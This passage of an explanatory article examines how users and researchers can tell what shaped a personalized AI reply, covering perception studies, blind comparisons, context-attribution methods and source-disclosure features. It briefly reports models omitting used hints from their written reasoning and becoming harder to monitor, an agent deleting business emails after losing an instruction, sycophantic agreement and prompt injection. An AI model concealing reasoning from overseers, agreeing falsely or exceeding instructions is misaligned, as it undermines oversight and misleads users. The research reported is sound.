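On the first day, the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember, but its users already reported being less receptive to its advice than the control group did. The researchers suggest this may be because its system prompt already contained instructions on how to personalize. Those instructions could also account for some of the difference in how personalized the chatbot seemed at the end, which makes the cause of that difference hard to identify. Participants could describe in their own words how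 the chatbot had used their information, but the ratings didn't test whether they could trace a reply to a particular conversation or questionnaire answer.

### When style and opinions shift

People can judge a chatbot with a fixed style to be more adaptive than one that adjusts to them. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) had 162 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. One version had instructions to be helpful, friendly and moderately formal throughout. Before each reply from the other version, software counted small words, such as pronouns and articles, in the user's last five messages. It then gave the model instructions for adjusting its style, for example by being more casual.

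Participants rated whether the chatbot's style "seemed to adapt to the way I was talking". They rated the fixed version as more adaptive (4.14 out of 5) than the version that did adapt (3.74), a difference of d = 0.48. They were also more satisfied with the fixed version. Brandt and Wang suggest that frequent style shifts made the adaptive chatbot seem less coherent, though they didn't test this directly.

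Participants may have had little adaptation to notice. By the researchers' measure, the two versions matched users' style about equally well on average, although the match declined over the conversation with the fixed version and held steadier with the adaptive one. The score of 4.14 for a chatbot with no instructions to adapt is more surprising. Some of that impression could be accurate, because a user's messages can influence a model's style without special instructions. But participants gave this high score to a chatbot whose style was growing less like theirs.

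Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, offer less direct evidence. They asked 266 people to consider controversial questions, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some read a fixed statement, while others debated a chatbot that began by opposing their view. For one group of debaters, the chatbot also had personal details, including their age, job and related opinions. People rated the standard chatbot's sycophancy at 4.60 out of 9 and the personalized one's at 4.39, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

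This doesn't show that people failed to notice the personalization, since a chatbot can use someone's details without flattering them. The personalized chatbot also may not have been much more sycophantic. Its position shifted by an average of 1.48 points on a five-point scale during the debate, compared with 1.19 for the standard chatbot, and that difference could be due to chance.

Participants underestimated how far both chatbots moved toward their views. With the standard chatbot, the measured gap between the two sides shrank by about 44 percent of the scale, but by only 29 percent according to participants' own ratings. With the personalized chatbot, the figures were 48 and 36 percent. These comparisons are approximate because the scales measured slightly different things. Still, a user who doesn't notice the shift may mistake the assistant's agreement for independent support, when their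 own arguments produced it.

### Adaptation that isn't there

Experiments with games test false alarms more clearly, because researchers can tell players that a game adapts to them when it does not. Denisova and Cairns (2015), in *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, had 21 people play the survival game *Don't Starve* twice. They told players that in one session an adaptive AI would fit the world to their skill, but the game generated both worlds at random.

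Players readily described what they thought the AI had done, and all of them were surprised to learn the truth. Their descriptions were sometimes opposite. One wrote that it "put me into a safer environment", while another reported "far more dangers than the previous session". No two worlds were the same, so players could always find some difference to attribute to the AI.

Denisova and Cairns then had 40 other people play a single session and told only half of them about the supposed AI. Those who were told agreed more strongly that the game changed when they were doing too well or too badly (3.20 out of 5, compared with 1.90). They also felt more immersed. Some may have been repeating what the experimenter had told them, but others remained doubtful. "It's a random environment so difficult to tell if it's changed," one said. Users of chat assistants have the same difficulty, because random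 sampling makes the replies vary.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, found false alarms even when people could have checked whether a system was adapting to them. For their first experiment, they analyzed data from 255 people who solved 20 word puzzles. They told one group that the puzzles would not adapt, another that puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers, and a third that an AI would judge their stress through a webcam and adjust the difficulty. Everyone got the same puzzles in random order.

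Participants rated how well the puzzles had adapted. The average was 3.54 out of 7 among people who expected no adaptation, 4.00 among those who expected the webcam system and 4.30 among those who expected puzzles to respond to their mistakes. The groups didn't differ significantly in how many puzzles they solved.

People who expected the puzzles to respond to their mistakes gave the highest ratings, even though they could have watched what happened after each mistake. The random order may have misled them. People tend to fail on hard puzzles and succeed on easy ones, so a randomly chosen puzzle will usually be easier after a failure and harder after a success. This regression to the mean would have looked much like the adaptation they expected.

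Denisova and Cairns came closest to testing hits and false alarms together in a later study, *Player Experience and Deceptive Expectations of Difficulty Adaptation in Digital Games* (2019). In it, 120 people played a shooting game with a 90-second timer. For half of them, the timer ran faster or slower depending on their score, though the changes were too small to perceive. Regardless of which timer they had, a third of the players heard nothing about adaptation, a third heard only that the timer adapted, and a third heard how it worked.

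The adaptive timer increased players' immersion, and so did a full explanation of it, even for players whose timer was ordinary. If players could tell whether the explanation was true, it should have increased immersion more for those with the adaptive timer, but it didn't. Each of the six groups had only 20 players, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Immersion is also only indirect evidence of what players noticed. In a second experiment, with 60 people and a different game, being told about adaptation again increased immersion whether or not the game actually adapted.

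Something similar may happen with chatbots. In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), users perceived fewer hallucinations, or invented facts, in their university's own chatbot than in ChatGPT, but the researchers doubted that the difference was fully justified. Coincidences could also mislead users. In the simulated conversations by Yan and colleagues, assistants' responses sometimes matched facts about the user that they had never been given. A user who expects the assistant to remember them could easily mistake such a match for memory.

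### Why facts are easier to notice than tone

A clue is useful only if it would rarely appear without personalization. Suppose that half of an assistant's replies are personalized, and that a clue appears in a share h of those replies and a share f of the others. After seeing the clue, the chance that the reply is personalized is:

P(personalized | clue) = h / (h + f)

Suppose half of an assistant's replies are personalized. It mentions the user's job in 50 percent of the personalized replies and, by coincidence, in 1 percent of the others. A reply that mentions the job is then 98 percent likely to be personalized (0.50 / 0.51). If the assistant uses a warm tone in 70 percent of personalized replies and 60 percent of the others, a warm reply is only 54 percent likely to be personalized (0.70 / 1.30).

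The absence of a personal fact is much weaker evidence about whether a reply is personalized. With the same figures, a reply that doesn't mention the user's job still has a 34 percent chance of being personalized (0.50 / 1.49). The assistant may have used a stored fact without naming it.

Changes in emphasis should also be harder to notice than an explicit mention of a personal fact, but the experiments don't test this separately. In the stock experiment, whenever the chatbot changed the emphasis of its argument, it also mentioned a personal fact. The evidence on tone is more direct.

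People can notice style when they have something to compare it with. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants read answers from an AI imitating them and from an "Anti-User" meant to be unlike them. One said an answer felt personal because it mentioned national parks and a fear of heights, but participants commented most often on style and generally found the Anti-User easy to identify. They knew the voice being imitated well and had a contrasting version. In an ordinary chat, the user doesn't see how the assistant would have written to someone else.

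When people have no comparison, their expectations can affect their ratings as much as real changes do. The table shows how each change affected people's ratings of personalization or adaptation. Some values of d are calculated from the published averages and spreads, and the game result is an average over five questions. The last column assumes that ratings follow a bell curve.

| Source | What changed | Was the adaptation real? | d | Chance of a higher rating with the change |
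|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Replies named personal facts | Yes | 1.46 | 85% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Style matched personality | Yes | 0.33 | 59% |
| *Tailored to you* | Questionnaire summary | Yes | 0.79 | 71% |
| *Tailored to you* | Conversation summaries | Yes | 0.67 | 68% |
| Brandt and Wang | Style adjusted before each reply | Yes, but slight | −0.48 | 37% |
| Denisova and Cairns (2015) | Players expected adaptive AI | No | 0.97 | 75% |
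| Kosch and colleagues | People expected puzzles to respond to mistakes | No | 0.58 | 66% |
| Kosch and colleagues | People expected puzzles to respond to stress | No | 0.33 | 59% |

The false claim about a webcam raised ratings by as much as real style matching did, and the false claim about the game had a larger effect than five days of real personalization. These comparisons are rough because the tasks and questions differed and the game study had only 40 people. Still, they suggest that a user's impression of being understood is weak evidence of personalization unless the reply contains something specific.

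Users can also create such expectations themselves by saving a memory or writing a custom instruction. They then expect the assistant to change, much as the players did after hearing about the adaptive AI. This expectation could make ordinary variation look like personalization, though none of these experiments tested this.

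## Ways to find out: asking the assistant, checking settings and comparing replies

A user who wants to know what shaped a reply can ask the assistant, check its settings, or compare replies written with and without the suspected cause. Asking and checking take only a minute or two and can reveal possible causes, but only a comparison tests whether one of them made a difference.

### Asking for a name and checking the memory list

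In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues tested both quick methods in April and May 2025. They surveyed 1,200 people in the United States about when a chatbot should personalize its replies. In a separate field study, 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users pasted the researchers' questions into their own accounts and sent back the replies. All the ChatGPT users had GPT-4o mini, which is now an old model.

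The researchers tested whether a chatbot could report the information it had about a user by asking it "What is my name?", because they could check the answer. The table shows how ChatGPT replied.

| | ChatGPT gave a name | ChatGPT said it didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| User had supplied their name | 154 (61%), of which 9 wrong | 97 (39%) |
| User had not supplied it | 36 (24%), of which 15 wrong | 113 (76%) |

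A denial was weak evidence that ChatGPT didn't have the name. Of the 210 users who got a denial, 97 (46 percent) had supplied their name, compared with 63 percent of all 400 users. When ChatGPT gave a name, it was wrong 24 times out of 190. Gemini gave a name to only 67 of its 400 users and got 19 of them wrong, although Wang and colleagues thought Gemini probably had access to users' names.

The test can't show where the failures occurred. The model may have had the name in its context but replied that it didn't, or the product may never have put the name there. Some users may also have misremembered what they had told ChatGPT. In any of these cases, a user who asked what the assistant knew about them could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

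Checking the settings helps only people who know what to look for. In one study that had ChatGPT users open their memory list, 68 percent hadn't known it existed, including 55 percent of those whose list already had entries. Among users with entries, 23 percent planned to remove something and another 36 percent said they might. One participant said nothing in the list was true.

After seeing the list, 91 percent said they would use the memory feature. After asking 13 questions with personalization on, only 26 percent chose to keep it. Among Gemini users, whose chatbot personalized replies from their search history, the share fell from 92 to 27 percent. Wang and colleagues concluded that experiencing personalization matters far more than reading about it.

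But the two questions were worded differently. The researchers first asked participants whether they would use memory, yes or no. They then asked whether participants wanted instructions for turning personalization off, and two of the three answers implied turning it off. The researchers had also told ChatGPT users to switch memory on for the study and promised to show them how to switch it off afterward. Some may only have been restoring their old settings, so the drop probably overstates how many people changed their minds.

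The replies were often poor evidence of personalization. In the survey, 66 percent of people wanted the chatbot to personalize its answer to "What should I make for dinner tonight?", more than for any other question. Yet when ChatGPT users in the field study asked for five cuisines to cook, 378 of the 387 who got an answer were offered both Italian and Mexican food. ChatGPT also recommended Grindr, a dating app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom identified as queer men. Any of the others could have wrongly concluded that ChatGPT had inferred their sexual orientation from their chats.

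Wang and colleagues also asked the 1,200 survey participants to write an instruction telling a chatbot when to personalize. The most common theme, at 22 percent, was to exclude work from personalization, while 9 percent wanted personalization only for work. The 22 percent figure may be inflated because one of the researchers' two sample instructions excluded work. Many other instructions were too vague for a user to check, such as "Personalize where a unique response is required".

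### What the settings show now

Since the study, OpenAI has added the memory summary and the list of sources that can appear under a reply. These make it easier to find possible causes, but OpenAI says the summary can omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. The company also says that ChatGPT may use the name on a user's account when it can refer to past chats, so someone who has never typed their name into a chat could now get the right answer to the researchers' question.

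OpenAI still suggests asking ChatGPT what it remembers. Current models may answer better than GPT-4o mini did, but the name test involved a simple fact that a user could verify. It is much harder for a model to report which facts affected its reply.

### Why a model's explanation can be wrong

Suppose the assistant suggests lentil curry and the user asks why. The model generates its answer the same way it generated the suggestion. It can read its earlier suggestion and the rest of the context, but the context doesn't record how much each input raised the chance of lentil curry. Some of the model's internal calculations may contain information about the cause, but its explanation won't necessarily use that information.

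The assistant's explanation can therefore be little more than a plausible guess, like one an outsider could make after reading the same conversation. If the context contains "User is vegetarian", the model will probably mention that in its explanation. But if the assistant would suggest lentil curry in 12 percent of replies with that note and 10 percent without it, "Because you're vegetarian" would sound just as convincing even though the note made little difference. The model also has no dependable way to tell that a random draw picked lentils over chickpeas, so it is unlikely to give chance as the reason.

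The context may have changed between the two replies. If a product fetches memories separately for each message, it could miss the note that the user is vegetarian when they ask for dinner ideas, then retrieve it when they ask for an explanation. The model could then cite a note it didn't have when it made the suggestion.

The wording of a user's question can also make the answer less reliable. If a user asks, "Did you suggest this because I complained yesterday?", an agreeable assistant might say yes even if the complaint had no effect. The user can check by starting another chat and asking about a complaint they never made. If the assistant accepts that explanation too, its first answer is weak evidence that the real complaint had an effect.

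Many assistants now write out reasoning before they reply. This reasoning could be more informative than an explanation requested afterward, because it is part of the text from which the model produces its answer. But it can still leave out something important. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *Cross-Industry AI Safety Coalition Warns of Shrinking Window for AI Reasoning Oversight*, a foxxelabs article that summarizes such experiments, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent.

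An omission doesn't show that a model tried to conceal anything, although the article describes the models as hiding their reasoning. Both models date from early 2025, and a planted hint differs from a saved memory, so users can't infer from these figures how often a current assistant would fail to mention a memory that mattered. Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that models are getting harder to monitor, and 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with 6-minute problems for earlier models.

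Asking can still help. If the assistant names a correct, specific fact that the user hasn't mentioned in the current chat, the product probably had that fact, which gives the user a possible cause to test.

### A comparison that users can run

ChatGPT's temporary chats are well suited to such a test. Before starting one, users can choose whether it draws on their existing memories, custom instructions and plugins. Either way, it doesn't create or update memories. In regular chats, a long series of dinner requests could itself become part of the history that affects later replies.

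Suppose a user wants to know whether the custom instruction "I like quick meals" changes the recipes they get.

1. They write one request, such as "What can I cook tonight?", and decide what to look for, such as a shorter cooking time.
2. They paste the request into a new personalized temporary chat and save the reply. They then remove the instruction and do the same in another new chat.
3. They keep alternating until they have four replies with the instruction and four without it, all from the same model.
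4. They collect four more replies from unpersonalized temporary chats as a baseline.
5. Someone else removes the labels from the first eight replies and shuffles them. The user tries to pick out the four written with the instruction.

Alternating makes the user less likely to mistake a change in the system for an effect of the instruction. Hiding the labels prevents the user from judging a recipe to be quick just because they expected it to be.

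There are 70 ways to choose four replies out of eight, so a user who was only guessing would get all four right once in 70 tries and at least three right 17 times in 70, or about 24 percent of the time. Only a perfect score is therefore good evidence that the instruction made a noticeable difference. The test measures whether the replies differ, not which are better, so a user could get a perfect score and still think the quick recipes were worse.

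If replies without the instruction still look different from the unpersonalized baseline, other personal information may be affecting them. The user can then test a saved memory or another instruction in the same way, allowing time for any deletion to take effect.

### What the comparison can miss

A user can detect only a large effect from eight replies, since smaller effects take dozens or hundreds. If the user can't tell the replies apart, another possible reason is that the product has a second copy of the same information.

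An unpersonalized chat still has a hidden system prompt and, in rare cases, safety-related context. Location could also affect its replies. OpenAI says such a chat leaves out memories, custom instructions and plugins, but doesn't mention location. In the field study, Wang and colleagues asked for restaurant recommendations and set aside replies that named only chains. Users reported that 59 percent of ChatGPT's remaining recommendations and 81 percent of Gemini's were local. A user who got nearby restaurants in an unpersonalized chat might wrongly conclude that the setting had failed.

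Testing a memory by typing the same fact into the request can also be misleading. When Wang and colleagues added "Keep in mind that I am Black" to a request for movies, GPT-4o mini recommended *Black Panther* every time. With "White" instead, the model recommended it 6 percent of the time. In the field study, ChatGPT recommended the movie to one of 400 users, 200 of whom were Black. A fact in the user's message can have a far larger effect than the same fact in their account, so the comparison should leave the information where it normally is.

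Using a new chat for each reply is also important, because earlier messages can affect the answer. In another paper based on the same field study, Wang and colleagues simulated ten users by giving GPT-4o mini randomly chosen chat histories before asking it 514 exam questions. For 23 percent of the questions, at least one simulated user got an answer that hadn't appeared in ten runs without a history, though some of these answers might have appeared in ten more such runs.

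The comparison above takes 12 chats to test one instruction with one request, and few people are likely to go to that much trouble. The field study paid participants $12 an hour, but the researchers still limited it to 13 questions because many people in their pilot tests had dropped out when there were more.

*ConMem* (2026) describes a system that automates the comparison by generating one reply with a memory and one without it. A blind judge decides which reply is better. A separate auditor sees the memory and decides whether the assistant used it and whether it changed the reply. If not, the system counts the memory's effect as neutral, even if the judge preferred one reply, because the difference could be due to chance. But the auditor isn't blind, so it might mistake a coincidental match for an effect of the memory.

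### Measuring the effect of each input

Researchers call the automated version of this problem context attribution. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes inputs that cause a statement from inputs that support it. If an assistant misreads a sentence in a news article and states something false, the misread sentence caused the statement, but nothing in the article supports it. Assistants' citations are usually meant to show support, so they don't necessarily identify causes.

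The most direct way to look for causes is leave-one-out, which removes one input at a time:

effect of input i = E[score | all inputs] − E[score | all but i]

The score can be anything measurable about the reply, such as its length or whether the recipe contains meat. E stands for the average over many replies.

A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can avoid generating all those replies. In Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, the score is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the reply it originally gave:

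effect of input i = log p(reply | all inputs) − log p(reply | all but i)

If removing a memory lowers the probability of the reply from 0.020 to 0.005, the reply becomes a quarter as likely and the effect is ln 4, or about 1.39. The model can calculate each probability in one pass through the text, so measuring every input takes one pass with the full context and one more with each input removed. Users of ordinary chat apps generally can't see these probabilities or remove the system prompt, so the method is mainly useful to developers and researchers.

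### An example with three inputs

Suppose an assistant suggests lentil curry. Three inputs might be responsible: a saved memory that the user is vegetarian, an earlier message saying they have lentils to use up, and a custom instruction asking for quick meals. The table gives invented figures for how often the assistant suggests lentil curry with each combination of these inputs.

| Inputs in the context | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
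|---|---|---|
| Neither the memory nor the message | 5% | 15% |
| Memory only | 25% | 35% |
| Message only | 45% | 55% |
| Both | 50% | 60% |

Leave-one-out starts from the full context, where the rate is 60 percent:

- Without the memory, the rate is 55 percent, so the memory's effect is 5 points.
- Without the message, it is 35 percent, so the message's effect is 25 points.
- Without the instruction, it is 50 percent, so the instruction's effect is 10 points.

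These figures correctly predict the effect of removing any one input, but they are less useful for predicting the effect of removing two. Adding the effects of the memory and the message suggests that removing both would lower the rate by 30 points, to 30 percent. The true rate is 15 percent, because each of these inputs matters more when the other is missing.

An alternative is to try many combinations and fit a regression, a formula that estimates how much each input adds on average. With all eight combinations, the memory's estimate is simply the average of the four differences it makes:

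(20 + 5 + 20 + 5) / 4 = 12.5 points

The same calculation gives 32.5 points for the message and 10 for the instruction. The fitted formula is:

rate = 8.75 + 12.5 × memory + 32.5 × message + 10 × instruction

Each input counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. With only the instruction present, the formula predicts 18.75 percent, which is much closer to the true 15 percent than the leave-one-out estimate of 30 percent. For the full context, it predicts 63.75 percent instead of the true 60 percent.

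The two methods give the memory different scores because they measure different things. Leave-one-out is the better choice for a user who wants to know whether deleting the memory alone would change tonight's suggestion. The regression is better for finding which inputs matter across many possible contexts.

### Accuracy and cost

Trying every combination quickly becomes impossible, since 98 inputs have about 3 × 10²⁹ combinations. ContextCite instead tries a small random sample, in which each input has an even chance of being left out. It then fits a regression that pushes most of the scores to zero, because usually only a few inputs affect any one statement. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 combinations to score the 98 sentences in a context, while leave-one-out would have taken 99 passes.

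Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three sets of tasks. With only 32 combinations, ContextCite consistently matched or beat the alternatives at predicting how the model would respond when parts of the context were removed. One alternative used the model's attention weights, which govern how much it draws on each earlier token. This worked nearly as well for Llama but poorly for Phi, so attention isn't a reliable guide to causes.

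ContextCite also did well at finding prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document to take control of the assistant. When an injection changed the answer, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential input more than 95 percent of the time. But injections usually have a very large effect, so a saved preference that slightly changes the emphasis of a reply should be harder to find.

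AttriBoT speeds up leave-one-out with three shortcuts. It reuses calculations for the parts of the context that haven't changed, which saves about half the work. It can also test whole paragraphs first and then examine only the sentences in the most important ones, and it can estimate the scores with a smaller model from the same family. Together, these shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, and Liu and colleagues report that attribution can then take a thirtieth of the time needed to generate the reply. Speed is therefore not much of an obstacle, at least for developers who can run the model themselves.

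*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that may help with very long contexts. The method treats each token's influence as something that can be reduced gradually. It calculates how the output would respond to reducing the influence of many tokens at once, in random proportions, and combines the results to estimate the effect of removing each token. It then directly measures the effect of removing the tokens with the least certain estimates.

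For an error of about ε, the number of model evaluations is proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε, however long the prompt is, so halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of evaluations. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no method using the same kind of measurements could do fundamentally better. Their guarantee depends on an assumption they call stability, which roughly means that complicated interactions between tokens have little effect on the output. They found evidence consistent with this assumption in Llama-3.2-1B, but that model is far smaller than those behind commercial assistants.

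### What a low score means

An input can get a low score even when it contains the right answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods on three openly available models. It compared how each method ranked the inputs before and after a model had learned some of the same information through training. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical.

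Trinh and colleagues treat this as a failure, because an input that supports the answer can get a low score when the model already has the information. That is a serious problem for someone using the scores to choose evidence for checking a claim. But the low score may be correct for a user asking what changed the reply. If someone tells an assistant that vegetarians don't eat fish, the sentence supports a meatless suggestion, but the assistant almost certainly had that information already.

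Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity for signs of where an answer came from. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes, small classifiers trained to tell whether a model took an answer from its context or from its training. When the researchers paired facts that the model knew with unrelated passages, the probes attributed 92 percent of the answers to the model's knowledge. When either source could have supplied the answer, they attributed 87.1 percent to the context.

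This is consistent with the low scores, because a model may take an answer from the context even though it would have given the same answer without it. The probe identifies the source the model seems to have used, while leave-one-out measures whether the answer would have changed without that source.

### Tracing long tasks and stored memories

It is harder to tell what changed an agent's behavior when the agent works through many steps, because an instruction may get lost. *LMLineage* (2026) describes a reported incident in which an assistant deleted business emails after the software condensed its context and dropped an instruction not to delete anything. Testing only the remaining inputs would have missed that the lost instruction was the cause. The paper proposes a way to link each sentence an agent produces to specific passages in its inputs without access to the model's internals.

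Even a provider with complete records may be unable to tell whether a memory is useful. Behnam (2026) proved in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* that this happens when a product adds the same number of memories to the context every time. Suppose a product always adds two memories, and the assistant succeeds 60 percent of the time with every pair. It might succeed 40 percent of the time without any memories, with each one adding 10 points, or it might succeed 60 percent of the time anyway, with the memories adding nothing. Both explanations fit the records, and collecting more of the same records won't show which is correct.

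The provider could separate them by sometimes adding only one memory. If the memories help, the success rate should then fall to 50 percent. Behnam tested a method that varies the number of memories and sometimes includes relevant ones that the system has rarely used. On the HotpotQA question set, this raised the share of memories whose value could be determined from the records from 0.1 to 79.7 percent. It also lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 2.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by 2.7 points on LoCoMo, another question set.

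## Should assistants disclose what shaped a reply?

Few users will run a dozen test chats to find out why an assistant gave a particular reply. The provider's software assembled the context for that reply, so the provider could show the user what the context included. Several assistants now show part of it.

### What ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude show

In May 2026, OpenAI launched "memory sources" in ChatGPT, a list of some of the factors that shaped a reply. The list opens from a Sources button and can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected emails. Users can open some of these items. The list can omit factors, and VentureBeat reports that OpenAI has promised to make it more comprehensive over time.

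VentureBeat warns that the list could conflict with businesses' own logs of what their systems retrieved. Malcolm Harkins of the security company HiddenLayer told the site that the feature was "directionally useful but insufficient on its own". A business can at least discover a conflict by checking its logs, but someone using ChatGPT at home has only the list.

According to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*, Gemini lists "Previous chats" among a reply's sources when it has referred to old conversations. Google describes a similar label, "Your saved info", for facts the user has saved. It warns that Gemini may display either label incorrectly, so a user could see one under a reply that wasn't personalized. In January 2026, Google also began showing icons for the services that contributed to an answer, such as Gmail or Google Photos. PPC Land reports that users can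 tap an icon to open the email or photo.

Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* says only that Gemini "will try to reference or explain" what it used, and users can ask for more information if it doesn't. Li (2026), in *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users*, gives an example question: "Did you use any info from past chats". Gemini's answer is also generated, so it has all the weaknesses of a model's explanations of itself.

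According to Anthropic, Claude shows its searches of past chats and adds citations that link to the original chats. If a user has allowed Claude to remember sensitive topics, Claude shows a notice each time it saves something about one, so the user learns of a possible influence before it affects any later reply. Users can also ask Claude to write out its memories of them verbatim, which Anthropic suggests for people who want a backup or are moving to another assistant.

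### Four things a user might want to know

These displays answer different questions, and a user can easily mistake the answer to one for the answer to another.

| What the user learns | Example | Where users can find it now |
|---|---|---|
| What was available | The product has a note that the user is vegetarian | Memory summaries in ChatGPT and Gemini, the list of topics in Claude |
| What was retrieved | The product added that note to the context for this reply | Sources in ChatGPT, labels in Gemini, search steps and citations in Claude |
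| What made a difference | Without the note, the assistant would probably have suggested something else | No direct display, though Gemini can redo a reply without personalization |
| What changed since last time | The provider edited the system prompt yesterday | Release notes and published system prompts, for some products |

OpenAI describes its sources as information that "contributed to personalization", but it doesn't explain how ChatGPT determines that an item contributed. The safer reading is that ChatGPT had the item when it wrote the reply, not that the item changed the reply.

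Suppose the vegetarian user asks two questions, and each time the product retrieves the note about their diet and lists it as a source.

| Question | Meatless recipes with the note | Meatless recipes without it | Effect of the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What can I cook tonight?" | 95% | 40% | 55 points |
| "What can I make with chickpeas, spinach and coconut milk?" | 97% | 97% | None |

The same source appears under both replies, but it affected only the first. The second question already named three meatless ingredients, so the assistant would have suggested a chickpea curry to almost anyone. A user who sees "User is vegetarian" under that recipe would naturally conclude that the note produced it. A line in the system prompt limiting replies to 100 words could have removed half of the cooking steps, but the system prompt isn't among the sources that OpenAI describes.

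Gemini comes closest to showing users what made a difference to a reply. Google offers a "Try without personalization" option, which regenerates a personalized reply without the user's past chats, instructions or connected apps, so the user can compare the two. But the new reply is only one random sample, and the option removes all the personal information at once, so the user can't tell which item mattered. A user would still learn more by using the option several times than from any list of sources.

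Information about changes is the hardest to connect to a particular reply. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its own apps in release notes, and xAI publishes those of its assistant Grok in a public code repository. In July 2025, after Grok adopted racist personas, xAI blamed unauthorized changes to the prompt. Neumann and colleagues found that the company revised the prompt several times within a week, adding and removing instructions about political neutrality and viewpoints. Anyone could read the edits in the repository, but a person chatting with Grok that week would have had to think to look there.

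### Correcting mistakes

The most practical argument for disclosure is that it lets users find and fix errors in what an assistant has recorded about them. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) lists mistakes that Google has found in Gemini's personalization. Gemini might read a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets and start suggesting metal concerts, even though the user bought the tickets for their brother. It might plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them, an error that Google calls "tunnel vision". In either case, a link to the receipt or the old chat would quickly show the user what to correct. Without that link, they might keep rewording the request while the wrong assumption stayed in the context.

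Sources could also show why a correction had failed. In another of Google's examples, a user tells Gemini that they don't usually eat steak, and a week later it recommends a steakhouse. If the sources included the correction, the model presumably had it and still suggested steak, so the user would need to restate the preference. If they included only old restaurant bookings, the product may never have retrieved the correction, and the user would need to save it somewhere more permanent.

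This reasoning depends on the list being complete. If the list omits a second copy of a fact, deleting the listed copy can seem to do nothing. A partial list can therefore make someone more confident in a false explanation than no list would. Companies could reduce this risk by putting the warning about missing factors beside the list, where users would see it when drawing conclusions.

Partial lists are still useful for finding errors. Removing a false note about the user may improve later replies, even if the note didn't affect the current one. The objection is much stronger when people use the list to decide which of their actions worked.

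### Wasted effort, cost and overload

Disclosure could also save people from adjusting things that make no difference. During the Claude Code problems of spring 2026, some developers assumed they were causing the failures. Timely notice of each product change would have given them another explanation to consider before they rewrote their instructions.

But such notices could also create new false beliefs. Codex had dozens of feature flags, and if a product announced every change to flags like these, users would always have a recent change to blame for a bad reply. People who expect a system to have changed tend to perceive a change, as the experiments with supposedly adaptive games showed. A message that reads only "We updated the model" might therefore lead some users to mistake ordinary variation for a decline.

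A notice would be more useful if it included a measured effect, such as "replies are now about 20 percent shorter on average". Providers can calculate this from thousands of conversations. Users could then compare a specific claim with their own experience, and they would have less reason to blame the update for unrelated changes. Small changes with no detectable effect could go in a log for the few people who want it.

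Measuring what made a difference to one reply takes more computing. Generating ten replies with a memory and ten without it would take roughly 20 times as much computing as generating a single reply. Faster attribution methods avoid most of this computing, but running them on every simple question would still make little sense. A button that lets users request the measurement would limit the extra computing to replies they care about.

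More information also takes longer to read. The nine official Claude prompts that Neumann and colleagues collected averaged 11,714 characters, or roughly 2,000 words. A user who wants to know why a recipe was short would have to find the relevant sentence in a document several times longer than the recipe, and then guess whether that sentence made the recipe short.

### Autonomy and privacy

People may want to know when an assistant uses their personal details to persuade them. Someone who learns that an investment recommendation draws on their income and family situation can decide how much weight to give it, or ask for one that doesn't use those details. Disclosure gives them that choice, which matters even when the recommendation is good.

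Disclosure doesn't necessarily protect people from being influenced. Participants in the drug company experiment noticed the personal facts and were still more likely to change their rankings. A list of sources would probably have added little to what they already knew. Disclosure should matter more where personalization is hard to see, such as when a stored fact changes which options an assistant mentions first.

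Control over the information matters too. In the field study by Wang and colleagues, many people chose not to keep memory on after they had experienced it. A source shown under a reply, with a way to stop memory nearby, lets users decide based on a concrete example of what memory does, which a toggle in the settings doesn't provide.

However, the list can expose private facts. Dash and colleagues found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28 percent of the ChatGPT memories they examined and psychological insights about the user in 52 percent. If someone asks for restaurant ideas at work while a colleague is looking at the screen, a source titled "Managing anxiety before dates" could reveal far more than the restaurant names.

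Products can reduce this risk without hiding the sources from the user. ChatGPT keeps them behind a button and leaves them out of shared links. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive topics. Dash and colleagues propose a tool, Attribution Shield, that warns users when a message could lead to a sensitive memory and suggests another way to word it. Hiding the sources altogether would protect the user from onlookers, but the assistant would still have the information and could mention it in a reply.

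### Unfair treatment and secrecy

Suppose an assistant advises one user to ask for a salary of $70,000 and another, equally qualified, to ask for $80,000. If the first user got the lower figure because of their ethnicity or gender, they would have good reason to object, but neither user can see the other's reply. To contest the advice, the first user would need to know what influenced it. A list of retrieved items might not show this, because the model could have inferred their background from a name or a turn of phrase rather than a stored note.

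Users also can't discover a pattern of discrimination from one reply. To find one, researchers or regulators would need to compare many requests that differ only in the relevant detail. Giving auditors access would do more good here than adding another display for users, though a user's own record could still help start a complaint.

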